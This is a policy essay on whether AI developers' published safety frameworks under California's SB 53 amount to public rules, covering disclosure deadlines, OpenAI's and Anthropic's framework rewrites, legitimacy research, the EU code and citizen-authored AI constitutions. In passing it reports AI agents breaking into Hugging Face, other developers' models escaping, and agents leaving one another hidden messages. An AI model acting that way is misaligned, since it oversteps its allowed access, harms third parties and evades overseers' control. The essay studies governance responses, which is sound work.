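The European Commission has had much broader powers since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and access to a general-purpose model, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a provider to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can therefore act against a danger that a company's framework permits. In a penalty case under SB 53, a Californian court can only consider whether the company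 made the required disclosures, told the truth and followed its own framework.

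## Does publication come before the decision or after it?

By the time a Californian court judges whether a company followed its own safety framework, the company may already have rewritten the framework. People who see a change only after it takes effect have missed the chance to object while the company could still drop it, and can only hope to influence the next version.

### What SB 53 requires at each decision

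The table puts each deadline that the California Legislature set in SB 53 beside the event it concerns.

| Event | What is due, and when | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The company writes its framework | The finished text; no draft | Public |
| It reviews the framework, at least once a year | Nothing, unless it makes a material change | Nobody |
| It makes a material change | The new text and a justification, within 30 days after the change | Public |
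| It uses a new model in-house | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies | Office of Emergency Services |
| It releases a model | A report, before the release or at the same time | Public |
| It discovers a critical safety incident | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
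| The state reviews incident reports | An anonymised summary, every year from 2027 | Legislature and governor |

Only the release report has to be public by the time a decision takes effect, and the company may publish it when it releases the model.

Suppose a company weakens a safeguard in its framework on 1 March and releases a model under the weaker rule on 2 March. The new text and the reasons for it aren't due until 31 March, so for four weeks people could be reading a rule the company had stopped following. Hiding the change in its release report would be legally risky, because the report must summarise the steps the company took under its framework. A court might also decide that the published text binds the company until the replacement appears, though the legislators did not say so.

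The 30-day deadline starts only when a company makes a "material modification", a term the statute does not define. Reinterpreting a clause may not count. In February 2026, when OpenAI explained that its clause on misalignment safeguards was narrower than it looked, it did not change the text, so it could argue that the deadline never started. If it had amended the clause that day, it would have had to publish a justification by 7 March, assuming the clause was part of its statutory framework.

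A company doesn't have to publish a report when it starts using a model in-house. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so the public might never have received a report on it. A company also doesn't have to publish a release report when it lets outsiders use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, because the statute does not count that as deployment.

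SB 53 also sets no deadline tied to the decision to train a model, or to continue training one that has begun to misbehave. In September, OpenAI argued that the law's requirements start too late, and that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In August, in the last days of the legislative session, it had asked California to require monitoring during training. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that it was unclear whether legislators had time to act. Such monitoring would not by itself give the public any information.

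Regulators see changes sooner under the EU's code of practice, because companies that sign it undertake to send the AI Office any updated framework within five business days of adopting it. The company has already made its decision by then, but regulators have the power to ask about it.

The California Legislature did plan for outside views on one subject, the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, taking into account what academics, industry and others tell it. Before the state decides, outsiders can therefore influence which companies have to write rules, but not what the rules will be.

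### How a public agency changes a rule

American federal agencies usually have to make binding rules through notice and comment, a procedure Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes its proposal, invites anyone to comment, considers the comments, and issues a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. In most cases it must publish the final rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. California instead gives its AI developers up to 30 days after they change their rules to publish the change.

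The duty to answer comments is as important as the delay. The Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. If it ignores a serious objection, someone affected by the rule can ask a court to set the rule aside. A court can also make the agency start again if nobody could have foreseen the final rule from the proposal.

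Under this procedure, OpenAI would have published a draft of the change before it stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and critics could have sent in objections. The company could still have dropped persuasion, but it would have had to explain why the objections were wrong, and a judge could have found the explanation inadequate.

Notice and comment has well-known defects. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied comments on 40 federal rules in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) and found that agencies altered their final rules to suit business commenters but not others. Writing a rule can take years. Agencies can also bypass the procedure. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites research on agencies that use machine learning, where updating the model can change a rule without giving the public a chance to comment.

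The best objection to copying the procedure is that safety rules sometimes need to change overnight. If a developer discovers that its models can escape, it should not have to wait for comments before tightening their confinement. Federal agencies face the same problem, and the 1946 Act lets them skip the procedure when they have good cause.

This argument applies much more to tightening a rule than to loosening one. Adding a safeguard before telling anyone may inconvenience a company's own researchers, but it puts the public in no extra danger, whereas removing one exposes people to a risk they don't know about. Legislators could let companies strengthen their frameworks immediately but require 30 days' notice before they weaken them. Someone would have to decide whether a given change weakened the framework, since a company may replace one safeguard with another and call the result stronger.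 But SB 53 already requires companies to decide which changes are material, which is no easier.

### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, a few weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, such as running code, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. On 18 August the company publicly described the new safeguards and said that the Preparedness Framework would change.

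Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was rewriting the rules because its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds the company had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI stressed to reporters that the new measures were more than a reaction to the break-in. In its own announcement, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework, covering training as well as deployment.

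OpenAI therefore changed its practice first, then announced the change, and left the text of its Preparedness Framework until later. No new version appears to have come out by early December, more than three months after the announcement. OpenAI was right not to wait for a finished document, because these were emergency measures that made the rules stricter. The delay in writing them down is harder to defend, because until OpenAI does so, it can relax the measures without amending any framework.

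OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, so the 30-day deadline probably did not apply. The Frontier Governance Framework is so general that OpenAI could add or remove monitoring without changing the text. A vague framework rarely needs amendments that the company would have to justify.

The Safety Advisory Group or any of several senior executives can propose an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company. OpenAI promises to publish the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days of the update, as the statute requires. Nobody outside the company has a role in this procedure, though the safety committee belongs to the non-profit that controls the company.

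Outsiders did affect OpenAI's thinking in other ways. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the break-in, and in August the company said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will evaluate the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. That could produce better evidence than any public comment, because few members of the public can test a monitoring system. But evaluating a safeguard is different from helping to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and OpenAI has not published a draft of the new framework for anyone to comment on.

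The company spent more than three months on the rewrite after announcing it, so it would have had time for a 30-day comment period.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's rewrite went in the other direction. Its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives that day as its effective date.

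The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. According to thezvi, Anthropic argued that blindly following such a principle while competitors pressed on would not make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the changes, thought specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred aspirational goals.

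Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version has a roadmap of safety goals and a series of risk reports, with rules on how outsiders will review them. It also includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

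GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gave the rewrite qualified support in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the roadmap and risk reports for increasing transparency, though both still rely largely on Anthropic's reporting about itself. It also judged that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. But it worried that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements.

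GovAI and thezvi published after version 3.0 had taken effect, though anyone at Anthropic planning the next version could still read what they wrote. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the first day, sooner than the thirty days SB 53 allows. That deadline may not have applied to the policy, because Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

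Even if no objection would have changed Anthropic's mind, advance notice would still have been useful. A tenant who gets two months' warning of a rent increase may not be able to stop it, but she can look for another flat. Governments and rival developers had been able to plan around Anthropic's commitment to stop if going ahead was dangerous. With 60 days' warning, a legislator who relied on that commitment could have proposed a law to replace it, or at least asked the company to testify. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but people can rely on a revisable promise only if they hear about changes in time to respond.

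Anthropic has revised the policy often since then. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. The company issued four versions in the policy's first twenty months and, by its own numbering, five between January and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision gives critics more chances to influence the next version, but a reader who spends a month on an objection may find that Anthropic has already replaced the version it addresses.

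### Does giving reasons afterwards win people over?

Both companies explained their changes to the public only after making them. Experiments in political science suggest that such explanations can lead people to accept a decision even when they could not influence it.

In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam tested how openness affects people's acceptance of a decision procedure. They gave people short descriptions of representatives making decisions in schools. In some versions, the representatives met behind closed doors and explained their decision afterwards. In others, people learned how the discussion had gone. Transparency raised acceptance of the procedure, but a careful justification afterwards usually raised it as much as opening the meeting did. Opening the meeting raised it more only when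 the discussion came close to an ideal of fair and reasoned debate.

This result makes the 30-day justification look attractive to a company that wants people to accept its rules. The company can decide in private, explain itself well and gain about as much goodwill as it would from letting people watch. But the experiment measured only perceived legitimacy, and the readers who accepted the closed meeting had no more influence over it than those who did not.

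Acceptance may also be harder to win on the subjects that safety frameworks cover. De Fine Licht's *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014) compared policy areas in an experiment with about a thousand participants. Transparency tended to improve people's view of decision making, but the effect was weaker when the decision involved trading human life and well-being against other things. A reader who learns that OpenAI sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths may accept the company's rules less readily than one who never saw the number. That would be no reason to hide the number, since people's discomfort may be justified.

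Esaiasson, Mikael Persson, Gilljam and Torun Lindholm doubt that procedures matter much. Earlier research had long found that people accept decisions more willingly when they think the process was fair. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Esaiasson and his colleagues confirmed this in a large number of experiments, some with invented scenarios and some in real settings, but found that by far the strongest influence was whether people got the outcome they wanted. They concluded that a democratic government can do little to make a disliked policy acceptable by improving the way it decides.

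On this evidence, people who find a chatbot useful will probably accept its rules, however the company made them. The implications for catastrophic risk are less clear, because people can't see the outcome of a safeguard that works. Kees van den Bos and colleagues found in 1997 that people rely more on the fairness of a procedure when they lack the information to judge its outcome. So openness might influence opinion about safety frameworks more than Esaiasson's results suggest, and people would then be judging the rules by how the company explains them.

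A law that doesn't really limit the ruler can have a similar effect. In *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?* (2021), Yiqin Fu, Yiqing Xu and Taisu Zhang ran a survey experiment with urban residents of China, where the Communist Party has invested heavily in law without letting it constrain the party's leaders. Giving a government action a legal basis made it seem more legitimate, even when the action was unpopular, such as censoring online speech, and even when the law did not clearly make the state's behaviour easier to predict. People in China may answer questions about the state cautiously, and a company is not a state. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer could gain public acceptance just because its framework exists under a statute.

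No published experiment appears to have tested whether people accept an AI company's rules more readily when the company publishes them. The nearest evidence is Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), which reports thirteen experiments on people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI at work. Participants trusted them less than people and organisations that said nothing, and the researchers traced this to a loss of perceived legitimacy. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the users disclosed it themselves.

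Admitting to using AI to write a report is different from publishing a rulebook, so the result applies only loosely here. It does fit the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had a reason to come forward before someone else traced the agents to it.

Together these experiments are a poor guide to whether a rule is legitimate. Good explanations, useful products and a legal setting can all raise acceptance without giving people any influence over the rule, and an honest disclosure can lower acceptance.

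### Formal compliance that changes little

The sociologist Lauren Edelman used American law against workplace discrimination to study what happens when officials, as well as the public, mistake the appearance of compliance for the real thing. Congress banned discrimination in 1964 but left it unclear what employers had to do. Companies responded with visible measures such as anti-discrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers told employers that the law required these measures. Eventually judges began to treat employers that had them as employers that did not discriminate. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law was supposed to control had helped to decide what it meant.

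Edelman and colleagues' *When Organizations Rule* (2011) tested the last step using 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to defer to such structures without asking whether they worked. They deferred most when the person suing had little clout.

Some of these structures were still useful. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Employers that made particular people responsible for diversity, through plans, committees or dedicated staff, made the broadest gains in the number of women and Black people in management. Diversity training and evaluations did much less. Two employers could look equally compliant on paper when only one had made someone responsible for results.

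In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had a bad record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace ordinary enforcement.

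California's AI law partly fits Edelman's account. Developers invented the safety framework, and legislators then called it an "industry best practice" and made it compulsory. Each company must also describe how it builds "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, so companies can help set the standard officials use to judge them. When California sued, OpenAI pointed to its technical and independent reports, much as an employer might point to its grievance procedure.

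California's attorney general, however, treated OpenAI's published assurances as evidence against the company. No court appears to have ruled on a framework under SB 53, so nobody yet knows whether judges will accept having one as proof of care.

OpenAI's safeguards are not just for show, since the monitoring it added in August is expensive. But the company introduced its strictest measures only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its formal compliance document was in force throughout July and did not stop the break-in. Edelman described roughly this gap between a document that satisfies the law and conduct that reduces the harm.

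Short and Toffel's result suggests that closing this gap might require someone outside the company to watch closely and often, which the Office of Emergency Services is not set up to do. Abiri finds a further limit in the Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear appeals against its decisions to remove posts. He argues that the board's court-like procedures can make those decisions less arbitrary but can't justify Meta's power over public speech.

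### Does expecting to publish discipline a decision?

Defenders of SB 53 can reasonably reply that a publication deadline that falls after a decision can still influence it. A company knows before it changes a rule that it will have to publish and justify the change within a month. Executives who expect to explain a change on 31 March will think about the explanation when they decide on 1 March, and they will drop some bad ideas as a result.

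The clearest evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings after a five-year delay. Nobody could use a transcript to influence the decision it recorded. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used computers to compare the language of meetings before and after the change. They looked especially at inexperienced members, who had the most to gain from a good reputation.

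Inexperienced members came better prepared, covering more topics and using more figures when they discussed the economy. But they also became more reluctant to join the debate on what to do, apparently because they feared saying something wrong on the record. Hansen and his colleagues measured each member's influence on later discussion, and their results suggested that the gain from better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

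This supports the defenders, but the Federal Reserve publishes what its members said in the meeting, while SB 53 requires only the new text and a justification. An executive who made a poor argument in private can carefully prepare and publish a better one that played no part in the decision, and nobody will learn the real reason.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of psychological research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that people who know in advance that they must explain a decision tend to consider more evidence and criticise their own reasoning, provided the audience is well informed and they can't guess its opinions. People who learn this only after they have committed themselves tend to look for arguments that they were right. People who know what the audience wants to hear often just say it.

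AI companies know in advance that they will have to publish their rules, which should improve their decisions. But this knowledge can also make the published rules vaguer, because companies can guess fairly well what their readers want. Regulators want reassurance, investors want to hear that releases will continue, and a promise of "appropriate" safeguards suits both.

Anthropic's rewrite can be read both ways. Publication made the company more candid, because it could not quietly ignore a published commitment to stop and so announced the change and took the criticism. But the company may also have learned that changing a specific promise draws criticism, which would explain why Karnofsky preferred goals to commitments. If other developers learn the same lesson, the next generation of frameworks will be more honest but demand less.

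A comment period would keep the discipline of anticipating criticism, and the company would also hear objections it had not thought of while it could still act on them. Hearing criticism is much better than anticipating it, particularly when the critics know things the company does not. Hugging Face, for instance, might have told OpenAI a good deal about how an attack on a third party looks to the target.

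The prospect of publication also has no effect on decisions that a company does not expect to publish. For example, SB 53 never required OpenAI to tell the public that its staff had let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.

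## Can publication take the place of public authorship?

Even if a company published every draft, answered every comment and let outsiders inspect its work, it would still decide what its rules said. Some defenders of disclosure laws see no need to change that, because they think people who can read the rules can control the company in other ways. Others defend this arrangement only until governments know enough to write the rules themselves.

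### Users can read the rules and leave

Published rules let customers choose between companies. A novelist who wants a chatbot to help her write violent scenes can compare OpenAI's Model Spec with Anthropic's constitution, try both companies' models and pay for the one she prefers. If enough customers do the same, companies will have to write rules that people like, without a vote. Newspapers work roughly this way. Readers have no say in a paper's editorial policy, and few of them want one, because they can buy a different paper.

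This is a good argument about chatbot manners but a poor one about catastrophic risk. If the novelist cancels her subscription because she thinks OpenAI's biological safeguards are weak, she is just as exposed as before to a pathogen that somebody else makes with an OpenAI model's help.

Leaving can even make things worse. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that the customers who care most about quality, and who would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave. A developer with loose safeguards could lose its most safety-minded customers and then face less pressure from those who stayed.

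### The legislature required the rules

A transport minister's regulations are public rules even if no member of parliament has read them, because parliament gave the minister the job and can take it away. On this view, Californians wrote the safety frameworks indirectly, through legislators who required the frameworks and can replace them.

But a minister answers to parliament for what the regulations say, and California's legislators set no level of safety for companies to meet. SB 53 works more like contract law. A court will make a tenant pay the rent even though the public did not set it, and California similarly enforces promises that companies wrote themselves. But a lease binds only the people who signed it, while a company's safety framework determines how much risk is borne by people who never agreed to it.

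Companies also supplied much of what the legislators required. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, July 2025) described SB 53 as codifying voluntary agreements that leading developers had made. Legislators often adopt an industry's rules, which can make those rules public. If California had copied OpenAI's definition of "High" capability into the statute, it would have become a public rule, because OpenAI could no longer have changed it. Under SB 53, OpenAI can change the definition at any time, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

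The same test of who can change the rule applies to a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and took to Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), under the bill the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. California's statute uses the same numbers to identify the dangers a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government could step in.

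Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic called its proposals sensible and said it had been advocating them since June. If Congress debated and passed the draft, the rule might be bad, but it would be a public rule because Congress could amend it without Anthropic's agreement.

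Congress has left the companies' rules alone, but that is weak evidence that the public accepts them. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause to allow time for safeguards. Yet by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. A poll doesn't authorise anyone to do anything, but this one is a reason not to treat Congress's inaction as public consent.

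### Companies know more and can move faster

Developers hold much of the technical expertise, which *Trust but Verify* gives as a reason for letting them design their own safeguards. A regulator writing a detailed list of precautions in 2024 would probably not have thought of agents leaving one another messages in an internal software service. OpenAI's staff also missed the significance of those messages at first, but they could change the system within days of understanding it.

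Knowing how well a safeguard works is different from knowing how much danger people should have to accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, addressed the second question in 1986, when it adopted safety goals for nuclear power after several years of consultation. One goal was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. The engineers who ran the plants knew far more than the commissioners about pumps and valves, and they used that knowledge to meet the goal, but it gave them no better claim to choose the number.

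AI is harder to regulate in this way. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a valve fails, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a person will use a chatbot to plan a mass killing. A public body might have to begin with a less exact standard, such as a list of abilities that no model may have without specified protections, but it would still be choosing on behalf of the people at risk.

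Governments can also hire experts. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the governor's expert group that first recommended the approach, and has since moved to Anthropic.

The argument from speed is better. Even the strongest proposed federal bill would not bring most of its measures into force for 18 months, a very long time in AI. Somebody has to have rules in the meantime, and Lazar accepted that an emergency might justify a company acting without authorisation for a while. But urgency justifies only decisions that cannot wait, and the decision about how much risk is acceptable in next year's models can wait.

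### Disclosure can supply the evidence for later laws

Ziosi and colleagues start from what they call an evidence dilemma. A government that regulates AI early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by requiring companies to disclose what they do about risk and what they find, and by letting officials check those disclosures, so that lawmakers have more evidence when they write later laws.

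This is the best argument for SB 53, but it defends publication as preparation for public rules, not as a replacement for them. Ziosi and colleagues write that the law should not be "the final chapter". The argument therefore depends on whether the law produces the evidence, and its first year allows an early check.

| What came out in 2026 | Who disclosed it | Did SB 53 require it? | What followed |
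|---|---|---|---|
| Release report on GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | OpenAI | Yes, though not in such detail | A watchdog's complaint that OpenAI had broken its framework |
| Break-in at Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No | Calls from both companies for compulsory rules |
| Similar escapes by other developers' models (soon afterwards) | Anthropic and Meta | No | A coalition's letter to the Senate |
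| Warnings from insiders (summer) | Employees | No, though it may have protected some of them | The same letter |

SB 53 did not require most of the disclosures that led to calls for stronger law. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive asked for a law to force AI companies to disclose such attacks. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and, according to The Next Web, was the first major developer to do so. It wanted developers to monitor for serious incidents, meaning those in which a model's behaviour could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This fairly describes what had happened to Hugging Face, which SB 53 had not obliged anyone to report.

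A year before this request, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb the cost of compliance but young ones often could not. OpenAI now calls its strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that states pass compatible laws until these become the national standard. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also wants Congress to pass mandatory safety standards with a way to pause development. So OpenAI too is now asking for public rules, though it would like to influence their content.

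In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others. Citing the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts, they complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do or whether companies kept their commitments. They asked that the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards.

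By early December, Congress had three substantial proposals to consider, but none was law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to examine the models.
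- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. It too relies on independent examiners.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make models meet standards that the government sets. The regulator could limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities.

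These bills are harder to trace to particular disclosures. But the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and Hugging Face is the obvious example of such a party.

SB 53 deserves more credit than the table suggests. The state's first public-sector summaries are not due until 2027, and officials may have learned things from confidential reports. Companies that already have to publish frameworks may also find it easier to be candid about what they don't have to publish. And because the law sets a clear reporting threshold, it was clear that Hugging Face fell below it, so critics could ask for a specific change instead of having to argue for a new law.

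Even so, evidence that companies choose to release is a poor sample. It consists of incidents that somebody else had noticed or that a company was willing to admit. A lack of evidence can also justify company-written rules only until the evidence is available. SB 53 sets no end date for the experiment and does not specify what findings would be enough to end it.

### Thin and thick legality

Abiri distinguishes two things people may mean by putting power under law. Thin legality is the outward form of law, with public, stable rules that apply to future conduct and are applied consistently. Most of Fuller's checklist belongs here. Thick legality is law that a political community makes and owns, with reasons addressed to its members and real chances for them to challenge it. A company can achieve thin legality by its own efforts, but not thick legality, because its staff are not the community,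 however careful they are.

Suppose the owner of a shopping centre posts clear rules, applies them evenly, gives reasons to anyone she removes and runs a fair appeals process. Visitors have little to complain about. Then she starts enforcing the same rules in the streets outside. Her procedures are as good as before, but residents will want to know why she is in charge of the streets, and improving the appeals process would not answer that question. Abiri makes this objection to private AI rules, arguing that good procedure can justify how a company uses its power but cannot authorise it to hold that power.

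A defender of publication can reply using Abiri's own definition of "legitimacy" as a widespread belief that power is rightful, that is, perceived legitimacy. If that belief is what matters, and published rules produce it, publication would seem to be enough. The survey experiment in China found that a bare legal basis made government actions more acceptable.

Abiri answers that this effect was smaller than the effect of treating people fairly and giving them a voice. He adds that acceptance built on form alone is fragile, especially in democracies, where people expect to take part. He also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which a company publishes rules that do not constrain it and holds consultations that change nothing. These predictions could be wrong. People have lived with app stores' rules for years without a revolt, and if they came to accept AI companies' rules in the same way,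 Abiri's argument would be much weaker.

Lazar's argument, unlike Abiri's, would still hold if the people governed were content, because he asks whether they have authorised the power. The claim that publication cannot replace public authorship therefore rests more on Lazar than on Abiri. Abiri describes institutions that could provide the authorisation Lazar demands.

### People who are not users or who live elsewhere

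The four arguments for publication are weakest for someone like a shopkeeper in Nairobi who has never used a chatbot. She has no subscription to cancel and no vote in California. The companies' expertise does not show how much risk she is willing to bear. If disclosure leads to a better law in California, that law will be made for Californians.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, public authorship would give American voters a say in the standard, but she still would have none. She can at least read a published framework if she has an internet connection, and Kenyan officials could use it when they write their own rules. Abiri doubts that a single global rulebook would win recognition everywhere. He suggests that a national or municipal body could write the basic rules for a model and other places could add their own. Kenya could then decide how a model should treat Kenyans who use it, but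 it still could not regulate a training run in California.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Organisers usually choose the members of such assemblies by lot, so the shopkeeper would have the same chance of a seat as a Californian. But an assembly independent of governments would have no one to enforce its decisions. A random sample can also resemble humanity without people having given it any authority. The assembly's judgement would still be better evidence of what people around the world will tolerate than a company's guess.

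### Experiments in asking the public

Anthropic made the best-known attempt to let outsiders write a model's rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted online on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

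To choose the statements, the researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions, and found two. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the shares together. This protects the smaller group. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 69% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. The lowest score that got into the final document was about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares largely answers this objection for the two groups the researchers found, but not for a minority whose members were scattered across both.

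The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. When a user raised a contentious topic, it tended to recast the matter in positive terms where it might otherwise have refused. So ordinary people's rules did not make the model worse, which matters because companies often defend their control by appealing to their expertise. But the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution.

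Huang and colleagues openly list the decisions they made themselves. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion and removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals they considered unsuitable, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. They set the cut-off for inclusion so that the public's document would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's. Anthropic then decided what to do with the result, and later added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

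Later projects also left the final decision with the companies. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of gathering public views. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with the Model Spec, and chose which differences to act on. Google DeepMind ran five studies in which 2,508 participants in Britain picked principles for an AI without knowing whether they would be among the advantaged. They tended to favour helping the worst off, much as Rawls had predicted. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, who worked on the studies, said that such experiments could not settle the principles by themselves and that "democratically legitimate avenues" were necessary.

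Facebook went further than any of these companies. From 2009 it let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to obey the result if 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed ending the votes, and users voted on that proposal in December. Nearly nine in ten voters opposed it, but only about 670,000 of roughly a billion users had voted, so Facebook ended the system. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, blames low turnout. Facebook had also set the turnout rule, and users had no other institution to turn to when it withdrew their vote.

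### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code for general-purpose AI came out of a public process that no developer could cancel. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair working groups, and about 1,000 participants joined, including developers, academics, campaigners and copyright holders. The chairs published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text appeared in July 2025. The Commission and the member states then judged the code an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act.

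Abiri lists industry codes supervised by a regulator as one of the places where public authorship can happen, and the EU's code meets some of his conditions. Anyone could read the drafts, and officials who answer to elected governments approved the result. The code less clearly meets his condition of credible representation. Participants volunteered, which favoured organisations with staff to spare, and developers had separate workshops with the chairs. Campaign groups complained that this gave the companies too much influence.

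Like California, the code also leaves the central choice to the company. A company that signs must define levels of risk, explain which it considers acceptable and justify its reasoning to the AI Office, but it proposes the levels itself. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, though a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the AI Act by other means. The public therefore gained a real part in deciding what a framework must cover and a regulator that can reject a company's answers, but it did not set the threshold for acceptable risk.

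### A constitution for AI that the public writes

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposes a fuller alternative, in which a country would write a constitution for AI and require every powerful model used there to train on it, whether a company or a government ran the model. Abiri borrows the procedure from scholars of constitution-making, who compare it to an hourglass. After a campaign of public education, many people take part by sending in proposals and attending hearings. A small group of experts, officials and representatives then writes the text. Finally, the public debates the draft and ratifies it, perhaps in a referendum.

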